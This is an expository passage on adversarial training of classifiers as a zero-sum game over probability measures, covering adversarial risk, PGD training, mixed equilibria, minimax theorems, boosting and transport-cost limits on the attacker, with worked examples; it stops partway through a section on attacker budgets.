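# Adversarial training as a zero-sum game over probability measures, and what linear payoffs leave out

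## Adversarial examples, zero-sum games and measures

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. Ordinary training adjusts a model until it does well on a collection of examples. Adversarial training adds an attacker, usually a program, that first alters each example to make the current model fail. The model is then trained on the altered examples. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers. Theorists describe it as a game between a learner, who tries to minimize the model's errors, and an attacker, who tries to maximize them. In the most general form of the game, each player chooses a probability measure, which spreads probability over many options, instead of a single model or alteration.

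### Adversarial examples and adversarial risk

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. With changes too small to see, they got the image classifier AlexNet to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Random noise does much less damage. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of the answers correct, while deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

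Networks that otherwise perform very well still have this weakness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a network whose accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, falls from 94.78% to 0% under attack.

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is its correct label. Clean examples come from the data distribution P. The model has parameters θ, and the loss ℓ(θ, (x, y)) measures how badly it does on one example. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The ordinary risk of θ is its expected loss on clean data, which under the 0-1 loss is the probability of an error.

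Now let an attacker replace x by any x′ within a distance ε, the attacker's budget. For images the usual distance is the largest change in any single pixel value, and a common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The adversarial risk of θ is the expected loss when every example gives way to the worst one within reach, and the learner's problem is to make it small:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ sup over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of ℓ(θ, (x′, y)) ]

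"Sup" means the largest value, or the least upper bound where no largest value exists. It is inside the expectation E, so the attacker knows θ and picks a separate alteration for each example. Under the 0-1 loss, an example counts as an error if even one permitted x′ gets the wrong label. Robust accuracy is one minus this risk. Testers can't try every x′, so they run strong attacks and count the examples the model still labels correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

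The formula keeps the label y fixed while x moves, so every classifier can have a high adversarial risk even when the clean examples are easy to tell apart. Suppose half of the examples are cats at position 0 on a line, half are dogs at position 1, and ε is 0.6. The attacker can move both to 0.5, where any answer is wrong for one of them, so no classifier has an adversarial risk below 1/2. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, compare the definitions in the literature and note that under this one the risk can reach zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart. Some other definitions count an error only if the answer is wrong for the altered input itself, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial risk.

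### The standard training loop

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit classifier. Finding the examples took too much computation for this to be practical on a larger scale, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Later work built on *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made the min-max formula above the explicit goal of training and used gradients to optimize both halves of it. The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, which makes it useless for this, so they trained with cross-entropy, a smooth surrogate loss that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The training loop runs as follows.

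1. Take a batch of labelled examples from the training data.
2. Move each input x to a random point within the budget ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and shift every pixel value by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result lies outside the budget, project it back to the nearest permitted point. In symbols, x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇ₓℓ)), where Π is the projection.
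4. Repeat step 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Update θ by an ordinary gradient step that lowers the loss on the altered batch, then go on to the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 against an attack that took seven steps of size 2 within a perturbation budget of 8. The network scored 87.3% on clean pictures, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and 45.8% against a twenty-step version of the attack.

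Neither half of the loop solves its problem exactly. Steps 2 to 4 find a bad input, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted gradient ascent from 100,000 random points around each of several examples and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient methods rarely miss a much worse input. Step 5 is less well justified. Mądry and colleagues based it on Danskin's theorem, a classical result about the slope of a maximum, but admitted that the theorem's assumptions fail for their networks. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) later gave a counterexample to the corollary they used, showing that a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example may raise the adversarial loss, whatever the step size. This can happen when several alterations are equally bad, because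 an update that helps against one of them may hurt against another.

The loop still works, up to a point. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the budget of 8 classifies 93.6% of clean pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard battery of four attacks. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean pictures right. Even compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models at this budget are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures.

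### The game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number, the payoff, describes the outcome for both. In adversarial training, the payoff is the expected loss. A pure strategy is one definite choice. The learner chooses a single θ, and the attacker chooses a rule that maps each example to one altered version. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given choice by the opponent.

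*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a case that can be solved by hand. Inputs are points on a line. Half of the examples are negative and are all at 0. The other half are positive, with a quarter of the total at −1 and a quarter at +1. The attacker can move any example by at most 1. The learner has two classifiers, f₁(x) = −x − 1/2 and f₂(x) = x − 1/2, whose signs give the predicted label. So f₁ predicts "positive" only to the left of −1/2, and f₂ only to the right of 1/2. Without an attacker, each misclassifies a quarter of the data.

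The attacker does best to bring all the positive examples to 0, where both classifiers answer "negative". That settles half of the data. The negative examples at 0 can go left, which fools f₁, or right, which fools f₂, and no position fools both. The payoffs are therefore:

| | Negatives pushed left | Negatives pushed right |
|---|---|---|
| Learner uses f₁ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Learner uses f₂ | 1/2 | 1 |

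With pure strategies, the payoff depends on the order of play. If the learner commits first, the attacker picks the push that fools the chosen classifier, and the payoff is 1. If the attacker commits first, the learner picks the other classifier, and the payoff is 1/2. Moving second never hurts a player, so the payoff is never higher when the attacker commits first than when the learner does. The difference between these payoffs is the duality gap, which is 1/2 here.

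The gap closes when both players randomize. A learner who picks f₁ or f₂ with equal probability has an expected loss of 3/4 however the attacker moves the negative examples, provided that the attacker knows the odds but not the result of the toss. An attacker who tosses a coin for each negative example also causes an expected loss of 3/4 against either classifier. Neither player can gain by deviating alone, so the two strategies form a mixed equilibrium, and the value of the game is 3/4. Every game with finitely many pure strategies has a mixed equilibrium, but with infinitely many models and alterations, one is guaranteed only under further conditions. The value also depends on which classifiers the learner may choose. A classifier that always answered "negative" would err on half of the data whatever the attacker did, which is a lower loss than the coin toss gives.

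The same table shows how training can cycle. If the learner starts with f₁, the attacker pushes left, the learner switches to f₂, the attacker pushes right, the learner returns to f₁, and the cycle repeats. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, model training as alternating best responses and prove that it can fail to converge even for linear classifiers. The failure comes from features whose average in each class is within ε of zero. The attacker can push the two class averages past each other, and the learner's best response never keeps the sign of its previous weight on the feature. With enough such features and strong enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the weights never converge. The game still has a pure equilibrium, in which the classifier ignores those features. The proof assumes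 full best responses, whereas practical training takes small gradient steps, so the theorem does not apply directly to neural networks.

### Measures, marginals and couplings

A probability measure assigns each set of outcomes a number between 0 and 1. It assigns 1 to the whole space, and the probability of a union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their probabilities. The point mass δ_θ puts all the probability on the single point θ, so playing the pure strategy θ is the same as playing the mixed strategy δ_θ.

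The learner's measure, ν, is a probability measure over parameters θ. The attacked distribution, Q, describes the examples after the attacker has altered them. At the equilibrium of the three-point game, ν = ½δ_f₁ + ½δ_f₂, and Q assigns probability 1/2 to positive examples at 0 and 1/4 each to negative examples at −1 and +1.

The measure ν can represent a lottery, which draws one model for each use, or a single wide network whose output averages the contributions of many neurons. In the network, ν is the distribution of the neurons' parameters. The network is the main example in *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2023), and the letters ν, π and c follow that paper. The average of f₁ and f₂ is the constant −1/2, which classifies every input as negative, so the same ν has an adversarial risk of 3/4 as a lottery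 and 1/2 as an average.

From Q alone one cannot tell which clean example became which altered one. A coupling, π, supplies that. It is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z̃), where z is a clean example and z̃ its altered version. The distribution of one member of the pair, with the other ignored, is a marginal of π. The first marginal of a coupling between P and Q is P and the second is Q. In symbols, with Z for the space of all examples, every set A satisfies

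π(A × Z) = P(A) and π(Z × A) = Q(A).

Take two positions, 0 and 1, and let all examples have the same label. P puts 1/2 on each position, and Q puts 1/4 on 0 and 3/4 on 1. At least two different plans lead from P to Q:

| Probability that moves | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Plan B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both plans start with probability 1/2 at each position and end with 1/4 at 0 and 3/4 at 1, so they have the same marginals. They can still differ in total cost, ∫ c dπ, where the attack cost c(z, z̃) is the cost per unit of probability of moving an example from z to z̃. If c is the distance moved, the total cost is 1/4 for plan A and 3/4 for plan B. The attack cost may also be infinite. Meunier and colleagues set c to 0 for moves within ε that keep the label and to infinity for all others, which expresses the budget ε as a cost.

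### Linear, convex and concave functions of a measure

Two measures ν₀ and ν₁ have mixtures (1−t)ν₀ + tν₁ for every t between 0 and 1: draw from ν₁ with probability t and from ν₀ otherwise. A function F of a measure is linear if its value at every mixture equals the same mixture of its values,

F((1−t)ν₀ + tν₁) = (1−t)F(ν₀) + tF(ν₁).

It is convex if the left side never exceeds the right, and concave if the left side never falls below it.

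Expected values are linear in the probability measure, so the expected loss of a lottery is linear in ν and the attacker's penalty ∫ c dπ is linear in π. The squared loss of an averaged network is convex in ν but not linear. Suppose the correct output is 1, and two neurons would give 0 and 2 if each made up the whole network. Either alone has a squared loss of 1. Their equal mixture outputs exactly 1 and has a loss of 0, whereas a linear loss would equal the average of the two losses, which is 1. García Trillos and García Trillos show why by expanding the square, which leaves a term that integrates over ν twice.

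The maximum of several linear functions is convex, which is much of the reason for working with measures. Suppose the learner in the three-point game uses f₁ with probability p. Pushing left gives an expected loss of (1 + p)/2, and pushing right gives 1 − p/2. The attacker picks the larger, which is a V-shaped function of p with its minimum, 3/4, at p = 1/2. The same argument applies to any lottery ν over models. Each fixed attack gives a loss linear in ν, so the adversarial risk, as the supremum over attacks, is convex in ν. Adversarial risk is in general not convex in the parameters θ of a single neural network, and gradient descent on θ may stop far from the best network. The attacker benefits similarly from choosing a measure, because the payoff of a lottery against an attacked distribution, ∫∫ ℓ(θ, z) dν(θ) dQ(z), is linear in Q when ν is fixed.

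## The game with a linear payoff and a free attacker

The simplest game over measures starts from a function f(θ, z), the learner's loss when it plays θ and the attacker plays z. Write Θ for the learner's set of pure strategies and Z for the attacker's. The learner chooses a probability measure ν on Θ, the attacker chooses a probability measure Q on Z, and the problem is

min over ν, max over Q of F(ν, Q) = ∫∫ f(θ, z) dν(θ) dQ(z).

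Each player may choose any measure on its set. The attacker is free in the sense that it need not start from the data distribution P, which does not appear in the formula.

### From strategies to measures

Wang and Chizat (2023), in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, give an example in which each player picks a point on a circle of circumference 1. The payoff is

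f(θ, z) = sin 4πθ + sin 4πz + 2 cos 2π(θ + z).

Against an attacker at z = 5/8, a learner at θ = 3/8 has a loss of 2. Every small move increases the loss, so gradient descent stays there, even though the loss at θ = 7/8 is −2. A learner who can choose a probability measure can move a share t of its probability directly from 3/8 to 7/8, without crossing the region of higher loss between them. Its expected loss is then 2 − 4t, which falls steadily as t increases.

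The function f still has the same local optima, but F is linear in each measure because it is an expected value. Every local minimum of a linear function on a convex set is also a global minimum. Domingo-Enrich, Jelassi and colleagues (2021), in *A mean-field analysis of two-player zero-sum games*, call the step from f to F lifting the game to the space of strategy distributions.

Lifting also closes the duality gap in this example. With pure strategies, the learner's loss is 2 if it commits first and −2 if the attacker does. With mixed strategies, the game has an equilibrium with value 0, in which the learner plays 3/8 and 7/8 with equal probability and the attacker plays 1/8 and 5/8 with equal probability.

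The drawback of using measures is that the problem becomes infinite-dimensional, even when the strategies are points on a circle. One could restrict both players to a fine grid, but Wang and Chizat estimate that an error of ε requires (1/ε)^d grid points when the strategy set has dimension d, which is far too many when the strategies are the parameters of a neural network. Practical algorithms instead keep a limited number of points and move them.

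### When an equilibrium exists

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 provides the guarantee for finite games. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extended the result to infinite strategy sets when both sets are compact and f is continuous. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, compact means closed and bounded.

An equilibrium is a pair of measures that are best responses to each other. To prove that one exists, assign to each pair (ν, Q) the set of all pairs of best responses to it. Measures converge here if their expectations converge for every continuous function. Under this definition, the sets of measures are compact and F is continuous, so best responses exist, and a limit of best responses is also a best response. Since F is linear in each measure, any mixture of two best responses is a best response, so the set of best responses is convex.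 These properties meet the conditions of Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem, which generalizes Kakutani's finite-dimensional theorem. It follows that some pair belongs to its own set of best responses, and this pair is an equilibrium. The argument still works if a player is restricted to a closed convex subset of its measures, so a game with a constrained attacker can have an equilibrium too.

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, needed neither linearity nor full continuity. Let the two players choose from compact convex sets. Sion's theorem asks for two things:

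- The payoff is quasi-convex in the minimizer's choice, which means that the choices keeping it below any given level form a convex set, and quasi-concave in the maximizer's choice, which is the mirror image.
- The payoff is lower semicontinuous in the minimizer's choice, so it cannot jump up at a limit, and upper semicontinuous in the maximizer's, so it cannot jump down at one.

Under these conditions, the order of play makes no difference. A corollary requires only one of the two sets to be compact. A linear payoff always meets the first condition, so in the game over measures we need to check only compactness and continuity.

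Without compactness, the order of play can matter even with mixed strategies. Suppose that each player names a positive whole number, and the learner loses 1 if the attacker's number is at least as large as its own. Whoever commits second can answer the other's mixed strategy with a number large enough to win almost certainly, so the payoff is 1 if the learner commits first and 0 if the attacker does. In adversarial training, pixel values have a bounded range, but network weights have no natural bound. If the loss is continuous and bounded, Sion's corollary still makes the two orders of play equal, because the attacker's side is compact, but the learner may have nearly optimal strategies and no optimal one.

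Jumps in the payoff can cause the same problem. In Sion's counterexample, the attacker picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a number b between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if b = 0 and a < 1/2, or if b = 1 and a ≥ 1/2, and it is 1 otherwise. Whoever moves second wins, although both sets are compact and the convexity conditions hold. The failure comes from the jump at b = 1, where the payoff drops from 1 to 0 as a reaches 1/2.

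The 0-1 loss is also discontinuous, at the decision boundary. *Minimizing Regret on Reflexive Banach Spaces and Learning Nash Equilibria* (2016) restates an earlier theorem of Glicksberg's that covers many such cases. On compact sets, the game over measures has a value if f is upper or lower semicontinuous. The 0-1 loss is upper semicontinuous if it counts points exactly on the boundary as errors and the classifier's score varies continuously with θ and x.

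### What an equilibrium looks like

Take a small share t of the learner's probability, drawn evenly from all of ν, and put it on a single model θ. By linearity the payoff becomes (1 − t)F(ν, Q) + tV(θ), where

V(θ) = ∫ f(θ, z) dQ(z)

is the expected loss of θ against Q. The payoff therefore changes at the rate V(θ) − F(ν, Q). The subtracted term is the same for every θ, so theorists usually drop it and call V the learner's first variation. The attacker's first variation is U(z) = ∫ f(θ, z) dν(θ), the expected loss that z causes.

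V depends only on Q and U only on ν, so neither player's first variation depends on its own measure. This means there are no diminishing returns. A model that helps against Q helps at the same rate however much probability it already has. Returns can diminish when the payoff is nonlinear, as in the earlier two-neuron network with a squared loss, where shifting weight to one neuron helps only until the two have equal weight.

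Now let (ν\*, Q\*) be an equilibrium with value ρ. Neither player gains by deviating, so F(ν\*, Q) ≤ ρ ≤ F(ν, Q\*) for all ν and Q. Putting point masses into these inequalities gives

V\*(θ) ≥ ρ for every θ, and U\*(z) ≤ ρ for every z,

where V\* and U\* are the first variations at the equilibrium. Conversely, averaging these inequalities over ν and Q gives back the original ones, so they characterize an equilibrium completely.

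V\* equals ρ on the support of ν\*, the smallest closed set that carries all its probability. V\* is nowhere below ρ, and its average under ν\* is ρ. If V\* were above ρ at some point of the support, then for a continuous f it would be above ρ on a whole neighbourhood with positive probability, and the average would exceed ρ. By the same argument, U\* equals ρ on the support of Q\*. In the circle game, V\*(θ) = 1 + sin 4πθ is never negative and is zero only at 3/8 and 7/8, and U\*(z) = sin 4πz − 1 is never positive and is zero only at 1/8 and 5/8.

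So a player at equilibrium is indifferent among the strategies it uses and gains nothing by playing them in the equilibrium proportions. The proportions matter only because they keep the opponent indifferent. If the learner in the circle game moves to 60% on 3/8 and 40% on 7/8, its expected loss against Q\* stays at 0, but the attacker can now raise that loss to 0.4 by moving to 5/8.

Away from equilibrium, the Nikaido-Isoda error measures how much the players have left to gain:

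NI(ν, Q) = max over z of U(z) − min over θ of V(θ).

The maximum is the most the attacker could get against ν, and the minimum is the least the learner could lose against Q. Point masses are enough for both, because a linear function of a measure always reaches its best value at some single point. The error is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating, so it is never negative and is zero exactly at an equilibrium. If the learner plays 3/8 and the attacker 5/8 in the circle game, the error is 2 − (−2) = 4. Wang and Chizat also call this error the "duality gap", but it depends on the pair of strategies, unlike the gap between the two orders of play, which depends only on the game. Calculating the error takes a global search over both strategy sets. Wang and Chizat could do that with a grid in one dimension, but for large networks it is as hard as the original problem.

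### Three classifiers, and boosting

Suppose three classifiers each err on a different one of three examples, and the attacker picks the example. With pure strategies, the learner's loss is 1 if it commits first and 0 if the attacker does. If the learner uses the classifiers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the attacker picks the example that the most probable classifier gets wrong, and the expected loss is the largest pᵢ. This is at least 1/3, and equals 1/3 only if all three probabilities are equal. If the attacker picks the examples with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the learner picks the classifier that errs on the least probable example, and the expected loss is the smallest qᵢ, which is at most 1/3. The value of the game is therefore 1/3, and both players mix uniformly. The Nikaido-Isoda error of a pair of mixed strategies is the largest pᵢ minus the smallest qᵢ.

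Games like this one underlie boosting, a way to build an accurate classifier out of many poor ones. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) defines a matrix with a row for each classifier and a column for each example, with 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. It assumes a weak learner, an algorithm that beats guessing by some fixed γ > 0. For any weighting of the examples, the weak learner finds a classifier with a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ.

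In game terms, the learner can hold its loss to 1/2 − γ when the attacker commits first. By the minimax theorem, the learner can do as well when it commits first instead, so some lottery over classifiers errs with probability at most 1/2 − γ on every example. On each example, the correct classifiers therefore have more than half the weight, and a weighted majority vote makes no mistakes. For the three classifiers above, γ is 1/6, and the lottery errs a third of the time while the vote is right on all three examples.

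Freund and Schapire turn the argument into an algorithm:

1. Give all training examples equal weight.
2. Ask the weak learner for a classifier whose weighted error is at most 1/2 − γ.
3. Multiply the weight of every example it got right by a fixed number β below 1, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then let all the classifiers vote.

With three examples and β = 1/2, if the first classifier errs only on example 1, the weights become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. For n examples, a number of rounds proportional to (ln n)/γ² is enough for the vote to classify every training example correctly. The booster takes the attacker's role, but it can only reweight a fixed set of examples, not alter their inputs or labels.

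### A free attacker in classification

Now let the attacker choose any labelled example (x, y), where y is −1 or +1, and let f be the 0-1 loss. Suppose the learner's classifiers include the two constant ones, one that always outputs −1 and one that always outputs +1. Then the value of the game is 1/2, whatever P is.

The learner can guarantee an expected loss of 1/2 by choosing between the two constant classifiers with a fair coin toss. Exactly one of them is wrong on each example, so the expected loss is 1/2 against every Q. The attacker can guarantee the same loss by taking any single input x and labelling it −1 or +1 with equal probability. Each classifier gives one answer at x, which is wrong half of the time, so every θ, and therefore every ν, has an expected loss of 1/2. These two strategies therefore form an equilibrium. With k classes, the same argument gives an expected loss of 1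 − 1/k, which is an error rate of 90% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

Every optimal learner also has an accuracy of exactly 1/2 on clean data, even if one of its classifiers would make no mistakes on P. At every x, an optimal ν errs with probability at most 1/2 on each of (x, +1) and (x, −1). These two probabilities add up to 1, so both are exactly 1/2.

Changing the cost of errors changes the value of the game, but the value still doesn't depend on the data. *Of Dice and Games* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2024) analyses random guessing as a game in which one player picks a distribution over answers and the other a distribution over labels. If a false positive costs w₊ and a false negative costs w₋, the value is w₊w₋/(w₊ + w₋). For example, if a false positive costs 1/4 and a false negative costs 1, the learner answers "positive" four times out of five, and its expected cost is 1/5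 for either label. The paper also proves that this value is the threshold for boosting. Any learning algorithm that guarantees a lower cost on every distribution of inputs, with the labels fixed, can be used to build one whose cost is arbitrarily close to zero.

What the data contribute is visible in a game where the attacker is only partly free. Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, let it choose any distribution that agrees roughly with the training sample on a list of simple rules h, each with outputs between −1 and 1. For every rule, the average of y·h(x) must be within λ of its sample average. The value of this game is the minimum of

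1/2 − Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

over weights wⱼ for the rules, where mⱼ is the sample average for rule j and the weighted sum of the rules must stay between −1/2 and 1/2 at every input. The learner starts from a coin toss, and the sample can only improve on it. Once λ is at least as large as every |mⱼ|, the attacker may use a distribution with completely random labels. The best weights are then all zero, and the value is 1/2 again.

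Fixing the labels removes the coin toss, but the payoff still doesn't depend on P. Suppose each input has one correct label and the attacker chooses only the input. The attacker's best response to ν puts all its probability on the inputs where ν errs most often, so the learner has to minimize its highest error probability at any input, however rare that input is. If some classifier is right everywhere, this does no harm and the value is 0. Otherwise, it can greatly increase the error rate on clean data. Suppose one input makes up 99.9% of P and another 0.1%, and the learner has one classifier that errs only on the rare input and one that errs only on the common input. Ordinary training picks the first classifier, which has a risk of 0.1%. Against a free attacker, the learner has to choose each classifier with probability 1/2, which raises its error rate on clean data to 50%.

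Keeping the attacker close to the data is not enough to prevent this. Wang and Chizat trained a small network on five labelled points in the plane against an attacker who set the weights of the points. The payoff was the margin (the label times the network's output), and the network was trained to maximize it. The attacker gave almost no weight to one of the points, and removing that point would not have changed the trained network. In two further experiments, the attacker could also move each point by up to 0.2 or 0.3, and again gave almost no weight to the same point. The definition Wang and Chizat started from would have ruled this out, because it requires a coupling whose first marginal is the training sample, so each point keeps its fifth of the probability. The problem they then solved requires only that every altered point be near some training point.

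### Problems that fit the model

In some problems, the aim is to ignore the frequencies in P. Boosting is one, because a perfect vote has to be right on rare training examples as well as common ones. Another is max-margin training, where a network has to make its smallest margin on the training set as large as possible. The attacker then reweights the examples and ends up putting all the weight on those with the smallest margin. A wide network averages its neurons, so its margin is linear in ν, and the linear game applies to it just as it does to a lottery.

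Generative adversarial networks (GANs) fit for a different reason. A generator with parameters θ produces artificial pictures, and a critic with parameters w scores pictures. In the main example of *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher, 2018), the payoff is the critic's average score on real pictures minus its average score on the generator's pictures. The critic tries to raise this difference, and the generator tries to lower it. Hsieh and colleagues let each player choose a probability measure over its parameters and show that the resulting game is the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a matrix game.

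A mixture of generators is natural here because drawing a generator at random and then a picture from it is itself a way to generate pictures. The resulting distribution is the average of the generators' distributions. Both players are free, but the average over real pictures is part of f, so the critic cannot replace the data. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained such mixtures on real data and found that they picked out clusters in the data while the generated samples remained good.

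## Restricting the attacker to the given data

A free attacker can choose examples unrelated to the data, but a pinned attacker must choose a coupling π whose first marginal is the data distribution P. The pinned attacker therefore starts with the clean examples, distributed according to P, and decides only where to move each one's probability. It can move all of an example's probability to one altered version or split it among several.

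In the earlier example, one input makes up 99.9% of P and the other 0.1%, and the learner has two classifiers that each err on a different one. Against a free attacker, the learner had to accept a 50% error rate on clean data. A pinned attacker that cannot turn one input into the other must leave 99.9% of the probability on the common input, so the classifier that errs only on the rare input has a risk of 0.1%, as in ordinary training.

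The condition on the first marginal does not restrict the attacker by itself. If the attacker can move examples without restriction, it can replace every clean example with a random draw from any Q, and this plan is a coupling of P and Q. The condition matters only with a limit on how far examples may move or a penalty for moving them.

### The attack set

Meunier and colleagues limit the attacker with the attack cost c_ε, which is 0 for moves within ε that keep the label and infinite for all others. The attack set A_ε(P) contains every distribution Q that the attacker can reach from P at a finite total cost. This total is an average over all moves, so it is infinite if moves with infinite cost have positive probability, and zero otherwise. The attack set is therefore the same for any finite limit on the total cost, including zero. Meunier and colleagues prove this in Proposition 1 and also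 show that A_ε(P) is convex and compact.

The set of distributions the attacker can reach from P is convex because couplings can be mixed. If π₀ couples P with Q₀, π₁ couples P with Q₁, and neither puts mass on forbidden moves, then their equal mixture couples P with the equal mixture of Q₀ and Q₁ and also puts no mass on forbidden moves.

The proof of compactness has two steps. First, the attacker cannot move probability off to infinity, because all but a tiny share of P's probability lies in some compact region and the attacker can move that probability at most ε outside it. Second, if a sequence of reachable distributions converges, some subsequence of their couplings also converges. The limiting coupling still has P as its first marginal and moves nothing farther than ε, so the limiting distribution is reachable too. The pinned attacker's set of strategies is therefore compact even if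 the input space is unbounded, whereas a free attacker's set of measures is compact only if Z is.

Proposition 2 connects the attack set with the usual adversarial risk. Let U(x, y) again be the expected loss of the learner's lottery ν on (x, y). Then

max over Q in A_ε(P) of ∫ U dQ = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ sup over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of U(x′, y) ].

The attacker chooses a whole distribution on the left side, and may randomize, whereas on the right it picks the worst altered version of each example. The left side is at least as large because moving every example to its worst version gives a permitted coupling. The expectation is well defined only if the rule that picks the worst version is measurable, and Meunier and colleagues prove that such a rule exists. The left side is also no larger, because any permitted coupling leaves each example within ε of its starting point, where the loss is at most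 the worst loss within that distance. The result requires the loss to be bounded and upper semicontinuous in the example, as the 0-1 loss is under the conditions already given.

So against a fixed learner, a randomized attacker gains nothing over the usual point-by-point one. In the three-point game, tossing a coin helps the attacker only when it has to commit first, because the learner could choose the right classifier for either fixed push.

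For a sample of N examples, the attack divides into N separate problems, in each of which the attacker has probability 1/N to place. Meunier and colleagues use this to replace the maximum with something smoother. They charge the attacker α times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its choice departs from a reference distribution over the permitted inputs. Up to the factor 1/N, the worst loss for each example becomes

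α log E[exp(U(x′, y)/α)],

with x′ drawn from the reference distribution. Suppose that half of the permitted inputs cause a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 0. The true maximum is 1, and the formula gives 0.62 for α = 1 and 0.93 for α = 0.1. The expectation is easy to estimate from random draws, but the paper's bound on the sampling error contains the factor exp(M/α), where M is the largest possible loss. For M = 1 and α = 0.1 that factor is already about 22,000.

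### From attacked distributions to couplings

More generally, the game may penalize the attacker for moving the data. The attacker's payoff is then the learner's loss on Q minus the transport cost C(P, Q), the smallest value of ∫ c dπ over all couplings π of P and Q.

This cost is not linear in Q. Let P put probability 1/2 on each of the positions 0 and 1, and let c be the distance moved. Moving all the probability to 0 has cost 1/2, and so does moving it all to 1. The equal mixture of these two attacked distributions is P, which has cost 0, whereas a linear cost would give 1/2.

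García Trillos and García Trillos remove the problem by letting the attacker choose π instead of Q, since the cost ∫ c dπ is linear in π. In the example, the equal mixture of the two plans does cost 1/2, because it moves a quarter of the probability from 0 to 1 and another quarter from 1 to 0. Leaving everything in place gives the same Q at a lower cost, so an attacker maximizing over π would prefer that plan to the mixture. The change of variables preserves equilibria. An equilibrium in π becomes one in Q if we keep only the second marginal, and an equilibrium in Q becomes one in π if we choose a minimum-cost coupling for Q.

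The attacker now maximizes ∫ [U(z̃) − c(z, z̃)] dπ(z, z̃), where U(z̃) is the learner's loss on the altered example. Its first variation at a pair (z, z̃) is the quantity in brackets, the loss at the destination minus the cost of getting there. This does not depend on π, so what the attacker does with one example has no effect on what it should do with another. Its problem splits into one problem per data point:

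max over π of ∫ [U(z̃) − c(z, z̃)] dπ(z, z̃) = E_{z∼P} [ sup over z̃ of (U(z̃) − c(z, z̃)) ].

With the cost c_ε, the right side is again the adversarial risk. The split also holds when ν describes one wide network with a squared loss, because the attacker takes ν as fixed, even though the payoff is then nonlinear in ν.

Pinning changes the conditions for an equilibrium. A free attacker compares all examples with each other and uses only those on which U reaches the value of the game. A pinned attacker compares only the possible destinations of the same clean example, so an example keeps its full probability even if every nearby loss is low. In the Nikaido-Isoda error, the expectation above therefore replaces the largest value of U, and the learner's term has to include the cost of π. García Trillos and García Trillos say that the pinned marginal and nonlinear payoffs distinguish their game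 from the closest earlier work.

### Three ways to limit the attacker

Let d(z, z̃) be the distance between two inputs with the same label, and infinity if the labels differ. Three restrictions are common:

- A per-example budget requires d(z, z̃) ≤ ε for every move.
- An average budget requires only that ∫ d dπ ≤ ε, so the attacker can save on some examples and spend more on others.
- A price sets no limit, but the attacker pays λ for each unit of distance, so that c = λd.

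Suppose all examples belong to one class, a classifier labels them all correctly, and each lies at distance 1 from the decision boundary. The loss is the 0-1 loss, and points on the boundary count as errors.

| Restriction | Attacker's best response | Error rate | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example budget of 0.2 | Cannot reach the boundary | 0 | 0 |
| Average budget of 0.2 | Moves a fifth of the examples by 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
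| Price λ below 1 | Moves every example by 1 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Price λ above 1 | Moves nothing | 0 | 0 |

The price and the average budget are related by duality. The worst expected loss under an average budget ε equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_{z∼P} [ sup over z̃ of (U(z̃) − λd(z, z̃)) ] }.

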